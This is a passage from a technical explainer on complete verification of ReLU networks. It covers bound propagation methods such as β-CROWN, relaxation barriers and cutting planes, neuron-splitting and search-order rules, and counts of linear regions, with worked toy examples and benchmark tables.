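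If no input satisfies the splits, the bound can grow without limit. For example, the restrictions x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0 contradict each other. With the same multiplier β for both, the added terms are −β(x − 0.5) + βx = 0.5β. A large enough β lifts any bound above zero, so the verifier closes the subproblem. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without any linear programs. They also prove that, for fixed limits l and u, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits.

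As with α-CROWN, tuning the limits as well can give a tighter bound than that linear program. But each limit comes from a bounding problem with its own slopes and multipliers, so a network with L layers of d neurons would have on the order of L²d² numbers to tune. Wang and colleagues reduce this to the order of L²d by letting all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes and multipliers. The combined problem is no longer concave, so gradient ascent may miss the best setting, but the bound it finds is still valid.

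### Bounding many subproblems at once

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is fast when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Bound propagation mostly multiplies by the network's weight matrices, which are the same in every subproblem. Only the limits, slopes and multipliers differ. A program can therefore stack many subproblems and bound them all in one pass. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel on a GPU.

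Xu and colleagues bounded 200 to 400 subproblems at a time, depending on the network. They gave every verifier in their comparison one CPU and one GPU. On the "easy" properties of the network with 3,172 ReLUs, BaBSR took an average of 522.5 seconds and α-CROWN took 11.9, although α-CROWN needed 2,589 branches and BaBSR only 585. BaBSR took about 0.9 seconds per branch, roughly 200 times as long as α-CROWN. On a deeper network, BaBSR averaged 2,855 seconds and α-CROWN averaged 82.

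Wang and colleagues tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows averages for two of the networks. All the verifiers except the last one choose neurons by BaBSR's rule or a parallel version of it, so the differences between the other rows come mainly from the bounds and the hardware.

| Bounding method | Base: time, branches, timeouts | Deep: time, branches, timeouts |
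|---|---|---|
| Linear program (BaBSR) | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 2,751 s, 401, 39% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s, 195,480, 20% | 266 s, 12,723, 4% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 119,523, 17% | 106 s, 2,455, 1% |
| Tighter single-neuron relaxation | 382 s, 12,005, 7% | 190 s, 2,492, 2% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 509,609, 6% | 6.1 s, 205, 0% |
| β-CROWN with a better splitting rule | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |

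Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' times from earlier reports rather than running everything on one machine, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But differences between similar machines can't explain the gap between the first and last rows. On the Base network, the verifier in the last row examined about 1,760 branches per second, while BaBSR took more than two seconds per branch.

The multipliers helped in different ways on the two networks. On Deep, β-CROWN needed about a twelfth as many branches as α-CROWN with the same splitting rule. On Base, it used four times as many branches but took a third of the time. Part of that increase probably comes from hard properties, where a faster verifier gets through more branches before time runs out.

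Lagrangian decomposition, in the second row, also avoids linear programming solvers. It gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values that pass between them, then solves each layer's subproblem with a simple formula. Multipliers penalise differences between the copies and gradually bring them into agreement. The resulting bound is at best as tight as the linear program's. Xu and colleagues note that the method typically needs hundreds of iterations per branch-and-bound subproblem. In their tests, it was about as fast as α-CROWN on the hard Base properties but slower on the larger networks.

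### The limit of relaxing each neuron alone

Tuning the slopes can't give a verifier a better bound than the triangles allow. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that this limit applies to a large class of methods, including some that relax each neuron directly and others that use multipliers on the original, unrelaxed problem. Under mild conditions, the best bounds from these two approaches are equal, so switching between them doesn't improve the best bound. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

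They then measured how much it matters in practice. For each neuron, they solved linear programs to find the tightest limits l and u given the triangles in the earlier layers, and then solved the final problem exactly. No method in the class can give a tighter bound without splitting. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 years of CPU time.

The next table gives results for three networks trained on MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second network used adversarial training, which trains on images altered by an attack. The third used certified training, which includes computed output bounds in the loss. The last three columns show the percentage of test images that each method couldn't prove robust, including those the network misclassifies. The exact solver had an hour for each image and finished on every image only for the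 third network.

| Training | ε | Images an attack breaks | Exact solver | Best triangle bounds | Quick triangle bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the exact solver proved robustness on about 13% of the test images where even the best triangle bounds failed, so weak attacks can't be the only cause of the gap. The gap was much smaller after certified training, so the barrier matters less for some networks than for others.

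Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, attacks on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks first succeeded at ε values 1.5 to 5 times the largest at which the triangle methods could prove robustness. For networks with certified training, the ratio was below 1.5. The true robustness threshold lies between the two values, so these ratios may overstate the error of the relaxation.

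The two-neuron example shows where the error comes from:

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

Its limits of −2 and 2 are exact and its triangles are as small as they can be, yet the bound is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The triangles allow every combination of pre-activations z1 and z2 in the square from −2 to 2, including z1 = z2 = 2. In the real network, |z1| + |z2| is never more than 2, so the possible combinations form a diamond with half the square's area. Separate limits on each neuron can't describe that diamond.

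### Using what neurons have in common

A verifier can get past the barrier without considering several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of just its pre-activation. In the example, the triangle gives ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. Over the square, two stronger inequalities hold:

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x1 and ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2.

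The triangle's line is only the average of these two bounds. For the other neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 also holds. Combining this with the bound 1 + x2 for the first neuron gives f ≥ 2.5 − (1 + x2) − (1 − x2) = 0.5, which is the exact minimum, so no split is needed.

But a neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a program has to search for the useful ones. The verifier in the fourth row of the CIFAR-10 table uses this kind of relaxation on a GPU. On the Base network, it needed about 40 times fewer branches than β-CROWN with the same splitting rule, but spent about 70 times as long on each. Wang and colleagues conclude that in most settings the extra computation and the difficulty of an efficient implementation cancel out the benefit.

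Multi-neuron relaxations describe the outputs of several neurons together. If r1 and r2 are the two ReLU outputs in the example, adding their triangle limits gives r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 2. Checking the four activation patterns shows that the stronger inequality r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1 also holds. This inequality gives f ≥ 1.5 − x1, so f is at least 0.5, again without a split.

Such a constraint also fits into bound propagation, with a multiplier γ. Because r1 + r2 − x1 − 1 is never positive, adding γ times this expression to f keeps the bound valid. For γ between 0 and 1, the triangles then give

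f ≥ 0.5 + γ − x1,

with a minimum of γ − 0.5. The bound rises steadily from −0.5 at γ = 0 to the true minimum of 0.5 at γ = 1. The verifier MN-BaB, from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. The main difficulty is choosing which neurons to combine, since 1,000 unstable neurons already form 499,500 pairs.

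A constraint like this is called a cutting plane, or cut, an inequality that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends bound propagation to general linear cuts. These can include the on/off switches δ from the mixed-integer encoding, so a cut can exclude an activation pattern that never occurs.

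For example, when x1 is between −1 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1, no input to the toy network with pre-activations 2·x1 and x1 − x2 turns the second neuron on while the first is off. The inequality δ2 ≤ δ1 expresses this and can be added as a cut. At the input (−0.8, 0), the second neuron's true output is 0, but its triangle allows any value up to 0.4. The cut lowers this maximum to 0.2, because the first neuron's constraints allow δ1 to be at most 0.2 there. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, while a later verifier, BICCOS, infers them from branches it has already finished.

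*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input region that need no further work. In the two-neuron example, the first bound was f ≥ 0.5 − x1. This is positive whenever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample would need x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can discard the left three quarters of the square and recompute the limits on what remains. Both pre-activations now lie between −0.5 and 2, and each upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Together they give

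f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1,

which completes the proof. This takes two bound computations, compared with five in the original search. Clipping can also use the constraints from splits, and Clip-and-Verify applies them to the limits of hidden neurons as well as to the input box.

Fast branching can also make up for loose bounds. Each subproblem in β-CROWN is still subject to the barrier, but every split removes one neuron's triangle. Wang and colleagues stopped the search early and compared the share of images it had verified with the shares verified by tighter methods that don't branch. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, β-CROWN verified 72.7% of 1,000 images, averaging 7 seconds each. PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, verified 59.8%, averaging 42 seconds each, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 73.2%. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 70.5% in about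 21 seconds per image. SDP-FO, which uses a semidefinite relaxation that also constrains products of neuron values, verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. The SDP-FO figures came from its own paper because the method was too slow to rerun.

### When a better bound beats branching

In most of these comparisons, the input region is a box, where each pixel can change independently by up to ε. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the input region is a ball. The smallest box containing an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far with 784 inputs. Bounding each neuron separately creates the same problem inside the network, because the relaxation then has to cover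 combinations of pre-activations that no input in the ball can produce.

An earlier method, SDP-CROWN (2025), adds an ellipsoid to these limits, with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually turns the ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose it in a larger one whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. The enlargement is small when the network was trained with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Without this regularisation, the enlargement can be severe.

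Chiu and colleagues keep the rotated ellipsoid unchanged and describe the pre-activations as Wx + b for x in an ellipsoid, where W is the weight matrix and b the bias vector. This is exact in the first layer when the input region is an ℓ2 ball. In later layers, the only error in the ellipsoid comes from approximating the previous layer's outputs. They also tune the slopes of the linear bound freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

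Using this description directly would require a large matrix to have no negative eigenvalues (a semidefinite condition). The method replaces this with a stricter condition that is easier to check: after scaling, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In convolutional layers, most of these other entries are zero, and the GPU program skips them.

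They tested the method on 14 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, nine of them with Lipschitz regularisation. Without any branching, it verified more images on all 14 than β-CROWN and BICCOS, which both use branch and bound. The table shows the percentage of images verified on the five networks without Lipschitz regularisation. An attack gives the upper limit on this percentage, since an image cannot be verified if the attack succeeds on it.

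| Network | Upper limit | β-CROWN | BICCOS | New bound, no branching | New bound with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 75.5% | 24% | 25% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

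The new method was also faster, averaging 10 seconds per image on the first network without branching, compared with 109 for β-CROWN. These results are strong evidence that on ℓ2 balls, a relaxation of the right shape can help more than many splits. The margin depends on the network, though. On a fully connected MNIST network with Lipschitz regularisation, the new bound verified 44% without branching, compared with 40.5% for BICCOS.

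The branch-and-bound tools had a limit of 150 seconds per image. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN averaged 147 seconds, so it ran out of time on almost every image and might have verified more with a longer limit. Chiu and colleagues left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure for generating cuts doesn't work properly for ℓ2 perturbations. Their mathematics extends to other kinds of region, but the comparison covers only ℓ2 balls, so it doesn't show that the new bound would beat β-CROWN on the box-shaped regions used in most verification benchmarks.

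Adding branching to the new bound still increased the number of verified images on 13 of the 14 networks, and raised the proportion verified on the ordinary MNIST network from 69% to 86.5%. To make each subproblem faster to solve, Chiu and colleagues compute the slowest part of the bound once, before the first split, and reuse it throughout the search. Each subproblem also starts with the multipliers of the one it was split from, so it needs only a few steps of tuning.

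## Which neuron is split next, and what is learned from a finished branch?

Fast bounds are of little use if the verifier splits on the wrong neurons. Consider again the function

f = 0.4 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1,

and call its two neurons A, which computes ReLU(2x), and B, which computes ReLU(x). The triangle relaxation gives only −0.1, so the verifier has to split. If it splits on B, a linear program gives a bound of 0.4 in both halves, and the proof takes three subproblems. If it splits on A and keeps the old limits for B, both halves stay at −0.1. The verifier then has to split on B in each half, and the proof takes seven subproblems.

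A useless split leaves two copies of the same problem, and ten levels of useless splits can leave 1,024. The safest way to avoid them would be to bound both halves of every possible split and choose the best. For a network with 3,172 neurons, this could require computing 6,344 bounds before each split. Practical rules are designed to choose nearly as well with far less computation.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

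A verifier can split the input region instead of a neuron. Suppose a first-layer neuron has n inputs with weights of equal size, and every input can vary by the same amount. Halving the interval of one input narrows the neuron's pre-activation range by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs but only about 0.06% for 784 pixels. Splitting the neuron removes its triangle completely, however many inputs there are.

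Splitting an input narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it. This helps explain BaBSB's success on the ACAS networks, which have only five inputs. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, cite earlier tests in which neuron splitting worked better on convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, splits inputs when there are few of them and neurons otherwise, according to Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. A small number of inputs doesn't guarantee success, though, as the TwinStream networks showed.

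### BaBSR: one score for every neuron

BaBSR scores all the unstable neurons with a single backward pass through the network. For a neuron with bias b and pre-activation limits l and u, let

s = u/(u − l) and g = −ul/(u − l).

These are the slope of the triangle's upper line and its height at z = 0. Let λ be the strength with which the neuron's output pushes f down. In the last hidden layer, λ is minus the neuron's output weight. For earlier layers, the backward pass computes it by multiplying by the weights and by the slope s of each unstable neuron on the way. The score is

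|max(0, λb) − s·λb − g·max(0, λ)|.

The first term stands for the neuron after the split, when it is off or on, and the other two stand for the triangle before the split. The score therefore estimates how much the split would change the bound. BaBSR splits on the neuron with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold, BaBSR uses a backup score, g·max(0, λ), which is the largest error the neuron's triangle can add.

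When the bias is zero, the two scores are equal. In the example, A has λ = −1 and scores 0. B has λ = 1 and g = 0.5, so it scores 0.5, and BaBSR makes the useful split by choosing B. The score is only a rough estimate in deeper networks, because it ignores how a split changes the coefficients of earlier layers.

### Filtered smart branching: testing a shortlist

De Palma and colleagues use scores like these only to draw up a shortlist. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), has three steps:

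1. Score every unstable neuron with BaBSR's formula, but with min(0, λb) in place of max(0, λb). The change is meant to favour splits that improve both halves.
2. In each layer, shortlist the neuron with the highest score and the one with the highest backup score.
3. For each neuron on the shortlist, compute a quick bound for both halves of the split. Choose the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound.

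A network with three hidden layers has at most six neurons on the shortlist, so the third step needs at most 12 bounds. Bound propagation computes these quickly enough that choosing a neuron took a negligible share of the running time.

De Palma and colleagues compared the rules on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, using 100 properties for each network and a one-hour limit. All the rules used the same bounding method. The properties suit a comparison with BaBSR because their creators chose each ε to make the property moderately hard for that verifier.

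| Splitting rule | Base: subproblems, time | Wide: subproblems, time | Deep: subproblems, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 146,700, 823 s | 67,496, 524 s | 15,443, 234 s |
| BaBSR with min for max | 125,989, 704 s | 38,477, 300 s | 13,573, 256 s |
| Trained graph neural network | 92,904, 634 s | 25,337, 275 s | 3,959, 88 s |
| FSB | 85,434, 546 s | 20,324, 247 s | 1,702, 32 s |

FSB did best on all three networks, and it beat a rule that a neural network had to learn in advance. The number of subproblems isn't enough to judge a rule, because replacing max with min (second row) reduced the number of subproblems on Deep by 12% but increased the time by 9%. The scores with min tended to select neurons in earlier layers, and after each such split the verifier had to recompute the limits of more neurons. FSB is also the "better splitting rule" in the β-CROWN results of the previous section.

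### Looking two splits ahead

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* treats FSB as a one-split lookahead and extends it to two splits. The verifier tries a split on each shortlisted neuron, splits each half again on a neuron chosen by an ordinary rule, and scores the results. This takes a lot of computation, so the verifier does it only in the first few rounds, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems.

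The version for the verifier Marabou counts how many other neurons become stable in each half. If a split makes *a* neurons stable in one half and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). For the same total, a balanced split scores higher than an uneven one, so counts of 5 and 5 give about 2.3, while 9 and 1 give about 0.8.

The trial splits can also prove facts about the whole subproblem. If a neuron's lower limit is above zero in both halves of a trial split, the neuron is always on, whether or not the verifier makes that split. For example, the pre-activation 0.5 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals 0.5 for x ≤ 0 and 0.5 + x for x ≥ 0, so its lower limit is 0.5 in both halves. Using these facts saved an average of 33 seconds per solved problem on one benchmark and did not change the number solved on another. The α,β-CROWN version omits this step because tighter limits can lead α-CROWN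 to choose different lower lines, which sometimes give looser bounds.

In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on a set of 235 whose input regions are defined by activation patterns. This 57% gain is the largest in the paper, but it used a depth setting of 5. With settings of 4, 6 and 8, Marabou solved 36 problems each time. On MNIST networks, the changes ranged from three fewer problems solved to 11 more, out of 500.

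The α,β-CROWN experiments compared lookahead with FSB on six image networks. Lookahead solved two more problems in total, and it reduced the average time on true properties that needed branching by 8% to 22%. The paper doesn't report the number of subproblems, so the time saved can't be compared with the reduction in tree size. Lookahead helps mainly on hard problems. It raised Marabou's time on one easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but cut it on one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds.

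### Splitting where the relaxation failed

A failed bound comes with a point at which the relaxation violates the property. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use this point to choose the next split. In bound propagation, the point is the corner x* of the box where the final linear function is lowest. If x* is not a real counterexample, the failure there must come from error in the relaxation.

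The rule scores each unstable neuron by multiplying max(0, λ) by the gap between the triangle's upper line and the true ReLU output at x*. BaBSR's backup score is very similar, but uses the gap at z = 0, where it is widest. A neuron with a negative λ scores zero because its error comes from the lower line, and α-CROWN can already reduce that error by adjusting the line's slope.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons that have equal influence on the output. The first has a pre-activation range from −2 to 18 and the second from −4 to 4. At x*, their pre-activations are 8 and 0, which gives gaps of 1 and 2. A rule based only on the width of the range would wrongly choose the first neuron. The example is weaker evidence against BaBSR, which with zero biases would score the neurons 1.8 and 2 and correctly choose the second. BaBSR and the gap rule would disagree if the second neuron's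 pre-activation at x* were 4, where its triangle touches the ReLU and the gap is zero.

Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN and tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks and one for MNIST. The table shows averages.

| Network | BaBSR: branches, time | Counterexample-guided: branches, time | FSB: branches, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
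| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

On Deep, the number of branches fell by more than 99%, but the time fell by only 28%. Most of these properties needed almost no branching under any rule (the median for BaBSR was a single branch), so fixed overhead made up most of the time. FSB needed the fewest branches on Deep but took the longest.

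On Wide, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the properties, but it averaged 58% more branches because of a few very long searches. Its main advantage over FSB is that it adds almost no work to each split. The results support using it when most problems are easy, but they don't show that it finds better splits than FSB, which needed fewer branches on all four networks.

### Which subproblem comes next?

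The verifier also has to decide which open subproblem to work on next. If the property is true, the verifier must close every branch, so the order doesn't change the total number of subproblems as long as the splitting rule depends only on the subproblem itself.

If the property is false, one counterexample ends the search, so the order of the subproblems can matter a lot. Suppose ten levels of splits lead to 1,024 leaves, and the verifier can find the counterexample in only one of them. It examines 11 subproblems if it makes the right choice at every split, and all 2,047 in the worst case. De Palma and colleagues take the subproblems with the lowest bounds first, between 100 and 1,600 at a time. A low bound may mean that a counterexample is near, but also that the relaxation is loose there.

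The verifier Oliva uses order-leading exploration, which directs the search towards subproblems that seem likely to contain a counterexample. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Their results for five networks add up to 44 counterexamples found by Oliva and 7 by α,β-CROWN. However, Oliva proved fewer properties, 284 compared with 364. All the tests ran on eight-core CPUs, and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so the results could differ on other hardware.

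Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, speeds up proofs rather than the search for counterexamples. Along any path down the tree, the bounds usually rise until one is positive, at a depth called the verdict boundary. An ordinary search computes a bound at every depth down to this boundary, whereas BMiner makes several splits at once and skips the subproblems in between.

One version of BMiner tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it finds a positive bound, then repeatedly halves the range that contains the boundary. If the boundary is at depth 12, it tries 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 10 and 11. That takes nine bounds instead of the 13 needed to try every depth from 0 to 12. The other version extrapolates from the bounds it already has. If the bound is −6 at the root and −3 at depth 4, a straight line through them reaches zero at depth 8, so it tries that depth next. After finding the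 boundary, BMiner still has to process the side branches it passed.

Bounds from α,β-CROWN can fall after a split, but on four of the five networks they never fell along at least 97% of paths. On the fifth, they never fell along 72%. A fall can waste time but can't make a proof wrong. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the extrapolating version of BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, and the doubling version reduced it by about 4%. The gains came from long paths, and on problems with few of them BMiner could be slower, taking about 17% longer in the worst case.

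### Learning a clause from a closed branch

When a verifier closes a subproblem, it has proved that no counterexample has the neuron states fixed in that subproblem. NeuralSAT records this fact for use in other subproblems. It adapts the method of SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Each neuron gets a variable that is true if the neuron is on and false otherwise. NeuralSAT fixes variables one at a time and computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, it adds a clause, a condition of the form "this neuron is on or that neuron is off", which every remaining candidate must satisfy.

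The function f = 0.4 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the verifier has made the poor split on A and is working on the half with A off. It splits on B. With B off as well, f is 0.4, so it closes that subproblem. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy the clause

A is on, or B is on.

This clause is correct but doesn't help with the rest of the tree. In the other half, A is on, so the clause already holds. The same is true of any clause that lists all the splits leading to a closed subproblem, because every other branch differs in at least one of those splits.

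A shorter clause can help. If B is off, f = 0.4 + ReLU(2x), which is at least 0.4 whether A is on or off. The proof never needed the split on A, so the verifier can record the stronger clause

B is on.

When the search reaches the half with A on, this clause immediately fixes B as on. There f = 0.4 + x with x ≥ 0, so the bound is 0.4 and no further split is needed. The whole proof requires computing five bounds instead of seven, so the clause saves some of the extra work caused by the poor first split.

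Long clauses become useful if the verifier restarts. VeriStable, the extension of NeuralSAT that Duong and colleagues describe, abandons its search tree when it has examined too many subproblems or has too many left to examine. It then restarts with a different order of splits but keeps all its clauses. In the new tree, a clause that was useless before may rule out a branch or fix a neuron without a split.

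### Finding neurons that a split has made stable

A split can make other neurons stable. In the example, turning A off restricts x to values between −1 and 0, and recomputing the limits of B then shows that B is always off. Turning A on makes B always on. If the verifier recomputes these limits after each split, even the poor split completes the proof in three subproblems.

VeriStable looks for such neurons during the search. It selects up to k undecided neurons, giving priority to those with a limit close to zero, since a small improvement could make them stable. An optimisation solver first tightens whichever limit is closer to zero, then tightens the other only if the neuron is still unstable. In a worked example with four hidden neurons, this raises one neuron's lower limit from −0.16 to 0. That leaves three neurons to split and halves the number of possible patterns from 16 to 8.

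Tightening limits can take more time than it saves. In one of De Palma and colleagues' tests on the Base network, recomputing the limits after every split produced an average of 56,824 subproblems and took 385 seconds. Computing them only once, before the first split, produced an average of 97,219 subproblems but took 329 seconds. VeriStable reduces the time spent on tightening by checking only k neurons at a time.

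Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. They created a set of hard problems from 38 MNIST networks and removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. Of the 90 left, 51 had a known answer. If the factor of 12 refers to these 51, NeuralSAT solved at most four, so the ratio is based on very few solved problems. The ratio also combines the effects of stabilisation, restarts and working on many subproblems in parallel. Clause learning alone can't explain the difference, because NeuralSAT already used it.

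### Turning closed branches into cutting planes

A clause has no effect until the splits have settled all but one of its conditions. BICCOS gets more out of a closed branch by turning it into a linear inequality in the switches δ of the mixed-integer encoding (1 for on, 0 for off). If the verifier has closed the subproblem in which the neurons in a set P are on and those in a set Q are off, every counterexample satisfies

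(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. For the subproblem with A and B both off, this becomes δA + δB ≥ 1. The relaxation allows fractional switches, so before any split it may contain a point with δA = δB = 0.3. The clause can't act on that point because neither neuron is fixed, but the inequality excludes it.

Unlike the cut δ2 ≤ δ1 in the previous section, which holds for every input to the network, a cut from a closed branch may exclude real inputs, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property. As with clauses, a cut that lists every split on the path does not help elsewhere in the same tree, so the verifier must identify which splits the proof does not need.

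In Chiu and colleagues' table for ℓ2 balls, BICCOS beat β-CROWN by only one percentage point on each network, though its advantage could be larger on box-shaped regions.

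## How many activation patterns can a network have, and how many does it have?

Branch and bound can prove a property without listing the activation patterns it covers. The number of patterns depends on the number of neurons and inputs, the arrangement of the layers, and the weights. Theorists first worked out the largest number of patterns a network could have, and later began to measure how many networks actually have.

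### One layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between off and on at a hyperplane, the flat set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. With one input this is a point, and with two inputs it is a line. The activation regions are the pieces into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. A formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975 gives their number. In n-dimensional space, m hyperplanes make at most

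C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. They reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position. For lines in a plane, this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights and biases almost always satisfy this condition.

For lines, the formula follows from adding them one at a time. The m-th line crosses the earlier ones at m − 1 points, which divide it into m segments. Each segment cuts one existing piece in two, so the new line adds m pieces. The plane starts as one piece, so m lines make 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces in total. Three lines therefore make seven pieces, although three neurons have eight conceivable patterns. In the missing pattern, every neuron is in the opposite state to the one it has inside the triangle that the lines enclose.

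The maximum number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. One layer of 60 neurons has at most 61 regions with one input and 1,831 with two. With 60 or more inputs it can have all 2^60, because the formula gives 2^m whenever the number of neurons, m, is no larger than the number of inputs, n. When m is much larger than n, the maximum is close to m^n/n!.

### How depth multiplies regions

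In a deeper layer, a neuron's boundary is straight inside each region made by the earlier layers, but it can bend where it crosses from one region to the next. It can also come in separate parts. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with one input x and three neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(1 − x), c = ReLU(4a + 2b − 3).

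The third neuron is on when x is below −1/2 or above 1/2. The other two neurons switch at 0 and 1, so the three neurons together make five regions. Three neurons in a single layer could make at most four.

Repeating such a layer can make the number of regions grow exponentially. The standard example is the tent map,

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it has two linear pieces on this interval. In T(T(x)), the inner function covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, and the outer function rises and falls each time, giving two peaks and four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers make 2^10 = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A network can do this with 20 neurons, two in each layer, because the next layer's weights can absorb the sum that produces T. A single layer of 20 neurons makes at most 21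 pieces on the entire line.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this process as folding. The function that takes (x1, x2) to (|x1|, |x2|) folds the plane along both axes, putting all four quadrants on top of each other. Any boundary that later layers create on the folded plane appears in every quadrant of the original. The paper's construction applies the same idea to each input separately, and with two neurons per input it gives the tent map at half the height. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already proved that deep networks can have many more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, but only in the limit of very large networks.

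Such networks are not isolated cases. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions, because every region has some volume to spare. If the weights are random, there is therefore a positive probability of getting at least as many regions as in the construction, though it may be tiny. Larger changes can destroy the effect. Halving the output weights of every layer in the tent map gives

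U(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises only to 1/2. In the next layer, the second neuron needs an input above 1/2 to turn on, so it never does, and the first simply passes its input through. Ten layers then compute the same function as one, with two pieces between 0 and 1 instead of 1,024.

### The largest possible number

Montúfar and colleagues give 2^N as an upper bound for N neurons, because different linear regions must have different activation patterns. They also prove a lower bound on the maximum by constructing a network. Suppose there are n inputs and L hidden layers with widths w1, …, wL, none of them below n. Then some choice of weights gives at least

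⌊w1/n⌋^n × … × ⌊w(L−1)/n⌋^n × [C(wL, 0) + … + C(wL, n)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each layer except the last divides its neurons equally among the inputs and folds each input's axis into ⌊w/n⌋ segments. The last layer cuts the folded space with ordinary hyperplanes, and unfolding copies its cuts.

Serra and colleagues improve the construction so that each axis folds into one more segment, which replaces ⌊w/n⌋ with ⌊w/n⌋ + 1. This requires layers at least 3n wide. For a single input and layers of at least three neurons, they find the exact maximum, (w1 + 1) × … × (wL + 1).

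Their upper bound for the general case is the sum of

C(w1, j1) × C(w2, j2) × … × C(wL, jL)

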